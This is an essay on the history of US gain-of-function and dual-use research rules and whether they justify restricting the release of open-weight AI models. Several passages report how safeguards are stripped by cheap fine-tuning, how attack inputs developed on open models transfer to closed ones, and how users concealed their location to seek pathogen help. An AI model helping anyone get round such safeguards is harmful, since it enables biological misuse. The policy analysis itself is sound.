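# Gain-of-Function and Dual-Use Research as Precedents for Restricting the Release of AI Models

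## How biology came to restrict research that could be misused

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is routine. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible, more deadly or harder to treat, usually to find out whether the same changes could happen in nature. These experiments overlap with dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research done for good ends whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The US government has spent two decades writing, suspending and rewriting its rules for overseeing both. Some researchers, including the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and members of the Centre for the Governance of AI, now cite that history as a precedent for restricting the release of powerful AI models.

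They are concerned with open-weight models. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Once a developer posts them for download, anyone can run the model on their own machines and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Under structured access, people use the model through a service that the developer controls and never hold the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. How far biology supports a preference for structured access depends on what the biological rules restrict in practice. Those restrictions have changed several times and are often narrower than the word "ban" implies.

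### The Fink report and the 1918 virus

The current US debate goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. It followed the anthrax letters of 2001 and several published papers that had alarmed security officials. The report described a "dual use dilemma", in which the same technologies can serve both human health and bioterrorism. Export-control lawyers had long used "dual use" for civilian goods with military applications, and the report extended the term to knowledge.

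Almost any microbiology fits that broad a description, so the committee also named seven "experiments of concern" that it thought deserved review before they began: those that would defeat a vaccine, confer resistance to useful drugs, make a pathogen more virulent, make it more transmissible, change the range of hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn an agent into a weapon. Six of the seven reappear, somewhat reworded, in the federal policy of 2026.

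Fink's committee wanted local biosafety committees to screen proposals, journal editors to review manuscripts closely, and a national board to advise. It did not propose to outlaw any of the experiments. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in 2004, but gave it no power to forbid anything. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board has up to 25 voting members, from microbiologists to specialists in law enforcement and scientific publishing, and takes up questions at the government's request.

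An early test came in October 2005, when Terrence Tumpey of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918. They wanted to learn why it had killed perhaps 50 million people, many of them healthy young adults. The same week, Jeffery Taubenberger's group published in *Nature* the last part of the virus's genetic sequence, which it had recovered from preserved tissue. Health officials consulted the board shortly before publication, when the laboratory work was already finished, so the board could advise only on whether to publish. It voted unanimously for publication and asked for added text on safety and the benefits to public health. The government then put the reconstructed virus on its list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only after registering with federal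 authorities.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011–2012

Six years later the board reached a different decision about two studies of H5N1, a bird influenza, and then reversed it. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but had hardly ever passed from one person to another, and some virologists thought it could not acquire that ability. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set out to learn whether it could, and which genetic changes public-health laboratories should look for in wild strains. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research.

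Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the NSABB recommended, for the first time, that journals print a study's general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to share those details with scientists who had a legitimate need for them. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of experiment, but it lasted about a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

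The board met again at the end of March to review revised manuscripts. It now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than early accounts had implied, and members had heard more about the use of the findings in surveillance. Also, nobody had found a workable legal way to give the redacted details only to some scientists, many of them abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

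The best-known attempt to withhold the details of a dangerous experiment lasted about half a year and ended in full publication. It still had a lasting effect on the rules, because it convinced officials that they should examine such work long before a manuscript existed.

### The rules from 2012 to 2025

The first federal DURC policy appeared on March 29, 2012, as the board began its second review of the H5N1 research. A project triggered review if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could be expected to produce one of seven effects, which were similar to those on the Fink list. The agency funding the work decided whether it counted as DURC and what to do about it. Officials could change the design of the experiment, require tighter containment, ask the researchers to withhold details or, as a last resort, classify the work or end the grant.

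A companion policy in 2014 moved the initial assessment to universities and other research institutions. As NIH implemented it, institutions that received federal life-science funding had to review every project on the 15 agents, regardless of who paid for it. Institutions that did not comply risked losing federal funding.

By late 2014, laboratory accidents had become a concern alongside deliberate misuse. That summer, the CDC disclosed that its staff had mishandled anthrax and had sent out influenza samples contaminated with H5N1, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. On October 17, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. Funding agencies, chiefly NIH, decided which projects the pause covered.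 Those projects could get no new federal money but faced no other sanction. The White House could only encourage researchers who already had grants or private backing to stop voluntarily.

Much therefore depended on how officials read the definition. In *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on the issue, described the deliberations of an NIH committee that advised on which proposals counted as gain-of-function. The dispute it recounts is on the public record. Officials later testified that coronavirus experiments in Wuhan had fallen outside the definition, while critics replied that some of the resulting hybrid viruses were more harmful in mice engineered to carry human genes.

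The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for what it called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A project needed review only if it was likely to create, transfer or use a pathogen that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious disease. The framework did not cover vaccine development or the surveillance of natural strains. NIH referred proposals to an HHS review group, which applied eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risks. NIH then made the final funding decision and could refuse the proposal or attach conditions. Only a handful of proposals ever went to the group.

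After COVID-19, many in Washington thought this arrangement was too patchy. The Congressional Research Service (2022) suggested that Congress consider a single biorisk policy to align oversight across agencies and give institutions a consistent review process. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that, as NIH noted, merged and replaced the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It sorted research into two categories, which West and Bohn (2025) explained to university administrators in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*. Category 1 was DURC, now covering many more agents, and institutions reviewed it together with the funding agency. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and a department-level panel also reviewed it. Researchers and institutions that violated the policy could lose current and future grants.

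That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and, until then, suspended federal funding for what the order called "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order covered research that involved any of seven outcomes, again recognisably derived from Fink's, and that could have significant consequences for society. Agency heads made the decisions, and an offender could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In an *Implementation Update* of May 7, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such research. On June 18 it issued a notice on terminating or suspending work already under way. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that some 40 projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis.

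### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) released the replacement, its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, on July 28, 2026, more than ten months late. The policy is dated July 20. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (NIH, 2026), the NIH director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The claim is fair if "prohibition" means a standing bar on federal money, since the halts of 2014 and 2025 were both temporary.

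The bar applies to research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones;
- disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
- conferring resistance to useful drugs or other interventions, or helping the agent escape detection;
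- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research falls under the policy only if it involves an outcome on the list and could also have "significant negative societal consequences", meaning harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Earlier rules mostly started from named pathogens, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) identifies the move from a list of pathogens to a judgement about consequences as the main change. This extends the policy to any microbe but leaves more to interpretation, which is one reason scientists have criticised the wording. The last outcome on the list includes the kind of work the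 NSABB approved for publication in 2005. The policy gives no examples of extinct agents, but Huxiu cites the 1918 virus as one that federal money could no longer help to rebuild.

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and can still get funding after review. Under the United States Government policy, the lead scientist makes the first assessment and attests to it in writing. If the scientist finds that the work might lead to such an outcome, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution prepare a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for avoiding the forbidden outcomes. The file then goes to a single government-wide panel, called the independent third-party review body, which makes a recommendation to the funding agency, and the agency decides. The panel should normally answer within 90 days,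 or within 30 in emergencies and for urgent national-security work. Despite the panel's name, the funding agencies set it up, and their officials may sit on it alongside outside specialists.

After a violation, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current grants immediately and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Grant contracts must also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which the government uses against people who get its money by making false statements. The review panel may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists reported nothing of concern.

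The policy, the strictest gain-of-function rule in US history, does not prohibit purely computational (in silico) research, even when it develops new models and software or uses them to design novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent designed by computer. The White House science office is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also contrasted this monitoring with the policy's prohibition, and noted that the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 had warned that AI could help malicious actors synthesise pathogens. The policy gives the group no deadline and no power to intervene, and it has no provision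 on the release of model weights.

Much of the system for carrying out the policy may not exist yet. Funding agencies had 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to issue guidance to institutions. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. However, its newest entry dates from November 16, the day before the deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects halted in 2025 on hold until both the guidance and the review panel are in place.

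### Stopping, defunding and withholding

A government can stop an experiment, refuse to fund it, or keep its results from circulating. These are different powers, and all three recur in this history. People arguing about AI often treat them as a single way that biology handles dangerous research.

The United States has restricted this research mostly by withholding funding. The pause of 2014, the framework of 2017, the executive order and the 2026 policy all work through grants. Officials therefore have strong influence over universities, which depend on federal money, but little over companies or foundations that do without it. The government acknowledges in the first footnote of the 2026 policy that ending all such research by US entities would require further legislation. For now, institutions outside the federal system are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent procedures and warned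 that not doing so may count against them if they later seek federal money.

The power to stop an experiment outright is rarer. The select-agent rules come closest because they are legally binding regardless of who funds the research, but they cover only listed pathogens and toxins, and they mainly govern who may hold them and under what conditions. The 2026 policy requires federally funded scientists to stop immediately, and to report within 24 hours, if their work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, though the penalties for not complying are mainly financial. Researchers imposed the 2012 halt on H5N1 work themselves, and it had no legal force.

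Control over publication is the weakest of the three and the most similar to keeping a model's weights private, because both restrict who gets a copy of something that already exists. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of federally funded basic research stay unrestricted unless the government classifies them. The 2026 policy barely changes this. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and a scientist's risk plan may include warning a journal before submitting a paper, but journals need only "consider" special review procedures. In the H5N1 case, the legal demand came from the Dutch government, which told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send his revised manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012, but challenged the requirement in court. In 2015 an appeals court disposed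 of the case on procedural grounds without settling whether he had needed a licence.

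## The case that the precedent supports restricting model release

People who cite biology in arguments about AI release make up to three claims. The likeness claim is that releasing weights resembles publishing a dangerous result, because both spread a hazard that nobody can take back. The causal claim is that models may help people do dangerous biology. The institutional claim is that the AI field should copy the review procedures that biology developed for dual-use research of concern (DURC). Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a released model might be impossible to take back but still be of no use to a bioterrorist.

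Esvelt makes the likeness and causal claims, and so do Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, which he co-wrote. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), make both with more hedging. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, an earlier GovAI paper, offer a way to test the likeness. The institutional claim belongs chiefly to Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They do not ask developers to keep weights private, and the writers who do ask for that rest little of their case on DURC. (The phrase "AI gain-of-function" also refers to deliberately building dangerous abilities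 into a model in order to study them, which is a separate question.)

### Hazards that nobody can recall

In January 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published an account of building horsepox, a little-feared relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, accepted that the work had physically harmed nobody and that specialists already knew such assembly was possible. The publicity worried him more, because news stories explained to a general audience what the method implied for deadlier viruses. He called this an "information hazard", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information that could cause harm.

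One well-meaning scientist can release such information even if the rest of the field objects, and nobody can get it back. Scientists also keep their plans secret for fear that rivals will publish first, so discussion of safety tends to start after the result is out. Esvelt therefore wanted confidential review of plans to synthesise viruses that can infect mammalian cells, before any experiment began. He also wanted all orders for synthetic DNA to be screened, since about a fifth of the market was then unscreened.

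Esvelt was not arguing for secrecy in general. He had helped develop CRISPR-based gene drive, a technique for spreading an engineered change through a wild population, and he published it after outside experts agreed it would be hard to misuse. A gene drive spreads slowly, sequencing detects it easily, and a later drive can overwrite it, none of which is true of a synthetic pandemic virus.

Other biosecurity specialists reached similar conclusions. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that proving a dangerous synthesis possible is not a good reason to carry it out. Lewis, Millett and colleagues, in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), included the H5N1 papers among their cases and found that existing security practice in biology was poorly suited to hazardous information. That finding supports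 the argument for caution, though it also gives less reason to copy biology's institutions.

Seger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to model weights, writing that an open release has no "undo" function. If a serious danger comes to light later, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and people who want the dangerous ability have reason to keep the old one. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards by running it without filters or fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. Weights also help attackers find inputs that defeat safeguards. Seger and colleagues cite research in which inputs developed on open-weight models also worked against closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude, so one company's release can help people attack another company's model.

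Under structured access, the developer can still act after release. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five worrying cases involving its Claude models. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that the users hid which countries they were in while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Anthropic blocked the chats voluntarily, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) points out that no legal guardrails backed this up. The cases show that a company can catch some people this way, but they don't show how many it misses. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on US policy, notes that a downloaded model has no logging and no company to refuse the request.

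Irreversibility makes a mistaken release more harmful, and how much more depends on who would use what is released and what others could do to stop them. It does not make a release dangerous by itself, since a harmless cookbook cannot be recalled after publication either.

### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe took up that problem after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed their terms from computer security. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maker first and tell the public soon afterwards, and disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. To see whether this holds elsewhere, Shevlane and Dafoe set out five factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Two of them, counterfactual possession (whether someone would get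 the knowledge anyway) and the capacity to use the knowledge, matter for both attackers and defenders, while the other three concern defence. They covered software in some detail, pathogens more briefly, and model weights in an appendix. Their factors apply to the three cases roughly as follows.

| Factor | A software flaw | A result about a pathogen | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counterfactual possession:** would people get the knowledge anyway? | Often. Flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries. | Less often. Original findings usually take expertise and a laboratory. | Seldom, for anyone who cannot pay for training. Rival developers and rich states may manage it. |
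| **Absorption and application:** can they use it? | Almost anyone can, given ready-made attack code. | Only people with the right skills and materials. | Many people can run or fine-tune a model. Carrying out its advice in a laboratory is harder. |
| **Resources for finding solutions:** how many more people will work on a defence? | The software's maker and other programmers. | Vaccine developers and public-health laboratories. | Outside researchers, who can examine the model closely. |
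| **Availability of solutions:** does a good defence exist? | Usually. A patch often takes weeks and removes the flaw. | Sometimes. Some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted vaccine development. | Not in the copies already released. Defence has to come from elsewhere, such as DNA screening. |
| **Cost of spreading the solution:** will it reach everyone? | Cheap, through automatic updates. | Expensive, since people need doses. | Uncertain. Holders of old copies can ignore a safer version. |

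Publishing a software flaw scores well on almost every row. Pathogen results and model weights both score badly on the last two rows, which is the framework's best support for the claim that they are alike. They differ on the first two rows because a pathogen result mainly helps people who already have laboratory skills, while weights are useful to a much larger group.

Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps experts who nearly found it themselves, and code helps less capable users. Model weights especially help people who can't afford to train a model, which for the largest models is nearly everyone.

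Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that holding back achieves nothing because another group will soon release the same thing. Everyone in the field can reason that way, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This advice does not ensure that the other group holds back.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their reasoning had little to do with biology. They expected AI misuse to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to fix than code. They also did not weigh the wider benefits of open science. Anyone who uses their framework to argue against open weights on biological grounds still has to show that downloading a model could help people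 do more biological harm.

### Whether models help people do dangerous biology

Gopal and colleagues tried to show this in 2023, using a model that is long outdated. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and had them investigate how someone might obtain the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The team chose that virus because immunity to its modern descendants makes it unlikely to cause another severe pandemic.

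Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. One had Meta's safeguards, and the other had been fine-tuned by outside developers to answer anything. The fine-tuning cost about $200, while renting the computing time to train the original would have cost roughly $3–6 million. Gopal's team then spent about $20 training the altered version further on virology papers, but this made no appreciable difference to its abilities.

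The team told participants to make their pretended murderous intentions obvious, because it wanted to imitate a future model whose safeguards worked perfectly, and Llama-2 refused reliably only when a request was blatant. The original version almost always refused these requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. The team then compared the transcripts with a private checklist of the information a person would need. No participant obtained enough of it in the one to three hours available, although one came very close. The altered model could supply the missing items when the team asked about them, but participants had lost much of their time to facts and references the model had made up.

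The experiment is good evidence that people can strip safeguards cheaply, but much weaker evidence of danger. Esvelt later acknowledged that nobody had attempted the same task with only a search engine. The argument also extrapolated from a flawed 2023 model to a dangerous future one. Gopal and colleagues thought that openly releasing existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but they were sure that releasing future models would. They answered the objection that the information was already public much as Esvelt had over horsepox. They argued that a model, even without revealing secrets, can act as a tutor who explains everything in one place, which makes a project look feasible, and that people act on what looks feasible.

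In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. By May 2025 he thought language models could soon widen that group, and in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), a presentation to the California Assembly, he expected substantial help from models within one to three years if progress continued. He noted that developers had repeatedly patched closed models after testers found dangerous answers, but could not do the same for open-weight models, which were still less capable. He argued that if future models gave world-leading scientific advice, sharing their weights would create "major security vulnerabilities without any foreseeable solutions".

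He found gaps in each of the technical alternatives. Developers can leave dangerous papers out of the training data, for instance, but the user of an open-weight model can feed them back in. Even so, he called withholding a model the most costly option. Developers would probably refuse without strong evidence of catastrophic harm, and producing that evidence would almost certainly create an information hazard by disclosing a method of causing the harm.

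Esvelt's more recent proposals also concern hosted models. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance's April 2026 report in the New York Times, quoted his complaint that companies cannot fix dangers that no expert has warned them about. Esvelt wanted the industry to withhold a wider range of biological information from all but approved users. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell access to closed models.

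That summer scientists showed that AI could help produce novel viruses. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026), a former White House science official, took this as a reason to build several layers of defence while there was time. In *AI-generated biological viruses?*, an interview recorded by Bedford and Lopez (2026) for the Boston broadcaster GBH, Esvelt explained how such viruses could help treat infections and also warned of misuse. The work was done by scientists, so it is not evidence that an untrained person could do the same.

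### Which rules would follow

Someone can accept that releasing AI models resembles dual-use research, and that it is dangerous, without wanting DURC review for AI. Gopal and colleagues explicitly drew their comparison with nuclear power, where plant owners must pay for the damage their plants cause, regardless of fault. Under their proposal, a developer that released weights, or failed to protect them from thieves and insiders, would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe that followed, whoever caused it. Lawmakers would set the threshold for a catastrophe, perhaps as a fraction of the deaths or economic losses of COVID-19. They could also cap the liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does for the US nuclear industry.

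Developers would have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to cover, and premiums for the rest would rise with the risk. Companies would then have a reason to pay for thorough outside evaluation, because it reduces the insurer's uncertainty. Since no panel would approve or forbid a release, this would avoid the disputes over definitions that have troubled gain-of-function policy, but insurers would have to price an event that has never happened.

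Seger and colleagues give governments more to do. They made five recommendations:

- developers and governments should recognise that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first;
- developers should base release decisions on rigorous risk assessments, which must consider how others could fine-tune the model for misuse;
- developers should consider alternatives that keep some of the benefits of openness;
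- developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together when it is safe to release each component of a model;
- governments should oversee open-source models and, where the stakes are high enough, enforce safety measures through liability law, licensing or fines.

The alternatives include releasing a model in stages, giving independently chosen auditors and researchers privileged access, and paying members of the public to report dangerous behaviour. Seger and colleagues admitted that these have shortcomings of their own. They did not call any existing model too risky to release. They wrote that capabilities in 2023 "arguably" fell short of the critical threshold for the most extreme harms, but thought it prudent to assume the next generation might reach it. They mentioned gain-of-function research as work that models could make easier, but did not offer its regulation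 as a precedent.

One of the co-authors, Richard Moulange, later treated access controls as useful but not sufficient in *AI designs genomes from scratch*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. According to a summary of the interview, most specialised biological AI models are already open-weight.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, want to extend DURC to AI. They see nothing in the Fink report's definition that limits it to the life sciences, and they rewrite each of the seven categories for language models. A change in the range of hosts a pathogen can infect becomes an increase in the range of people who can misuse a model, as copying one gets cheaper. Disrupting immunity becomes outpacing the watermarks, fact-checking and other defences that society has against false content. A more susceptible host population becomes a public that relies on AI-written text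 and code, and so could be harmed more by their abuse.

The translation loses some of the original's precision. A virologist can measure host range in a particular virus, while its counterpart describes how cheap a whole technology has become. Fink's list covered a few worrying projects, but the rewritten version would cover almost every capable language model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on powerful generative AI in general belongs under DURC.

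They propose few prohibitions. Their recommendations include standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, better training data, hidden watermarks and agreed rules for sharing responsibility. They also warn against overpolicing what models may say. They worry that rules for dual-use research of concern (DURC) could obstruct the online publication of models, and they want to minimize that loss. They concede that DURC relies on public funding, which the main AI developers do not need. They expect much of the benefit to be political, because the DURC label would show that governments take the technology's influence seriously.

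*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), by Jaspreet Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, draws on experience with dual-use research to identify which abilities developers should test for before deployment, so that protective measures could follow. It gives priority to two: greatly speeding up or simplifying the return of dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and substantially helping people create new variants of pathogens or entirely new biological agents. Both concern agents that could start a pandemic or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants. Unlike Grinbaum and Adomaitis's categories, these would not affect most models, and they resemble the outcomes that federal policy now singles out in laboratory research.

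Bloomfield and colleagues have since proposed tailored controls on the biological data used to build powerful models, as Beckwith (2026) summarises in *Flexible governance for biological data is needed to reduce AI's biosecurity risks*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, also favours tiers of access, with stronger protection for riskier data. Withholding a small body of data is closer to what the NSABB attempted with the H5N1 papers than withholding a whole model would be. It could also allow developers to keep releasing the weights of models that were not trained on the most dangerous data.

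Harvard's Belfer Center finds that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring review before deployment, outside audits or secure storage of model weights, and that oversight of the most advanced models depends too heavily on companies' voluntary restraint. To copy the review process for dual-use research of concern (DURC), Congress would probably have to give the government powers over private AI developers that it has never fully had over private biology labs.

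## The case that the comparison fails

Giving the government such powers would require a strong case, and critics deny that anyone has made one. Some dispute the evidence that language models help people do dangerous biology. Others accept that models may be dangerous but think that rules written for laboratory experiments are a poor fit for models, or have worked too poorly in biology to be worth copying.

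### Experiments without controls

In late 2023 a pseudonymous reviewer checked the citations about biological weapons in the GovAI report by Seger and colleagues. The reviewer wanted evidence that a model gives people information they could not easily find with a search engine or in a textbook, and that lacking this information is what stops people from making such weapons. If nearly all of the difficulty lies in materials, equipment and laboratory practice, even a model that teaches perfectly adds little danger.

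The citations contained hardly any such evidence. Some were to company statements, including one in which Anthropic judged that models could help a bad actor more than the internet alone but did not publish the data behind that judgement. Others were to speculative papers, or to a small experiment that policy papers cited often. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might carry out a biological attack. There was no comparison group with only the internet. The reviewer also complained that the papers cited one another and that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded many of the organisations behind them. Defenders replied that the foundation had also funded the institute where one of the reviewer's own sources was based, a researcher who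 thought knowledge was a minor obstacle.

The study by Gopal and colleagues, which appeared while the reviewer was writing, had the same gap, so nobody could tell how much the model had contributed. The reviewer remarked that someone could have run the same experiment on web search when it was new, and that few people would think the result justified banning search engines.

One of the study's authors conceded much of this. The author wrote that a search-only group would have made the work substantially more rigorous, and that the team had considered one and decided against it. The results did not show that the open-weight models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The author still argued that future models would act as tutors, and added that anyone confident that models would not help bioterrorists should also be willing to bet that they would do almost nothing for pharmaceutical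 research.

The reviewer's reply is harder to answer because it concerns open weights in particular. Most of what a beginner asks in a laboratory sounds innocent, and closed models answer those questions too. If the danger comes from ordinary teaching, keeping the weights private removes little of it. The author thought identity checks and safeguards on hosted models could address a significant share of the risk, but no experiment supported that judgement either.

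Jeff Kaufman, who worked with several of the paper's authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argued in a personal post, *Public Weights?* (jefftk, 2023), that the paper mixed two messages. The first was that publishing weights lets other people remove the safeguards, which he thought the paper demonstrated well. The second was that current models, once stripped of safeguards, already help people obtain the key information for causing a pandemic. The timed exercise with participants mattered only for the second message, and it needed a comparison group without a language model. Even that comparison would have been imperfect, since outside the exercise a determined person can take a biology class or pay an expert. Kaufman guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at 17 per cent. He still expected open-weight models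 to lower the barrier within a few years, and he regretted this because he thought it would be a great loss if people could use models only through a few cautious companies.

Some of the disagreement is about evidence that nobody will publish. Defenders of the research said people who work on biological risk rely partly on information they consider too dangerous to share. The reviewer answered that anyone who wants a law based on secret evidence should make the public part of the argument unusually easy to check and pay trusted opponents to examine the rest. Biology has had the same problem since the H5N1 papers, but in that case a board could read the full manuscripts before giving advice.

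### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the complaint about controls into a general test. The 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profit groups, but also from Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models. They asked for the marginal risk of a release, meaning the danger it adds beyond closed models or existing tools such as web search. A full assessment has six steps:

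1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They judged that Gopal and colleagues had at least partly covered the threat and the existing defences, but had left out the other four steps. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but cannot show by itself that open models have increased the danger.

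The test does not always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, the results had already harmed people, and good defences were hard to find. They judged that the models of early 2024 added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They also warned against treating closed models as a safe baseline, because users sometimes bypass their safeguards too.

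Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal-risk test gives no way to weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The test also doesn't specify who has to supply the evidence. Under the 2026 federal policy, a scientist whose work might produce a dangerous result has to analyse the risks before receiving funding. People who use the marginal-risk test to argue against restrictions usually expect those who favour restrictions to prove the danger first. Kapoor and colleagues accept that releasing weights is irreversible, so proof found after a model's release comes too late to prevent that release.

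Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research again in June 2025. Two of them had worked on the marginal-risk test, and others worked for Cohere and Mistral, companies that release open-weight models. They examined whether language models help people plan an attack and whether biological AI models help them design harmful agents. On planning, they found no study showing a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. They also stressed that getting information is an early step in a long process, since an attacker still has to make an agent in a laboratory and spread it. They found no experiment linking better information to success in the later steps.

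To show how high the remaining barriers are, they cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. One of their two sources was Esvelt's 2022 testimony to the US Senate, but he considered the number alarmingly large. Both readings are reasonable, because 30,000 people are a tiny fraction of humanity but far more than any government can watch. A tutor that made the skills easier to acquire would increase the number.

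These judgements all concern older models. The newest systems that Peppin and colleagues considered date from early 2025, and by then OpenAI had reported that its deep research tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Peppin and colleagues called biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate one, and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their view that biological AI models were too brittle to be very dangerous has held up worst, since scientists have now used AI to help produce novel viruses.

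### One experiment and a general-purpose model

A panel that reviews gain-of-function research considers one project at a time. It can ask what the scientists hope to learn, which organism might result and whether a safer method would answer the same question. A general-purpose language model is not tied to a single project. People can use the same weights to draft a contract, translate a leaflet or explain a virology paper, so withholding them affects every use at once.

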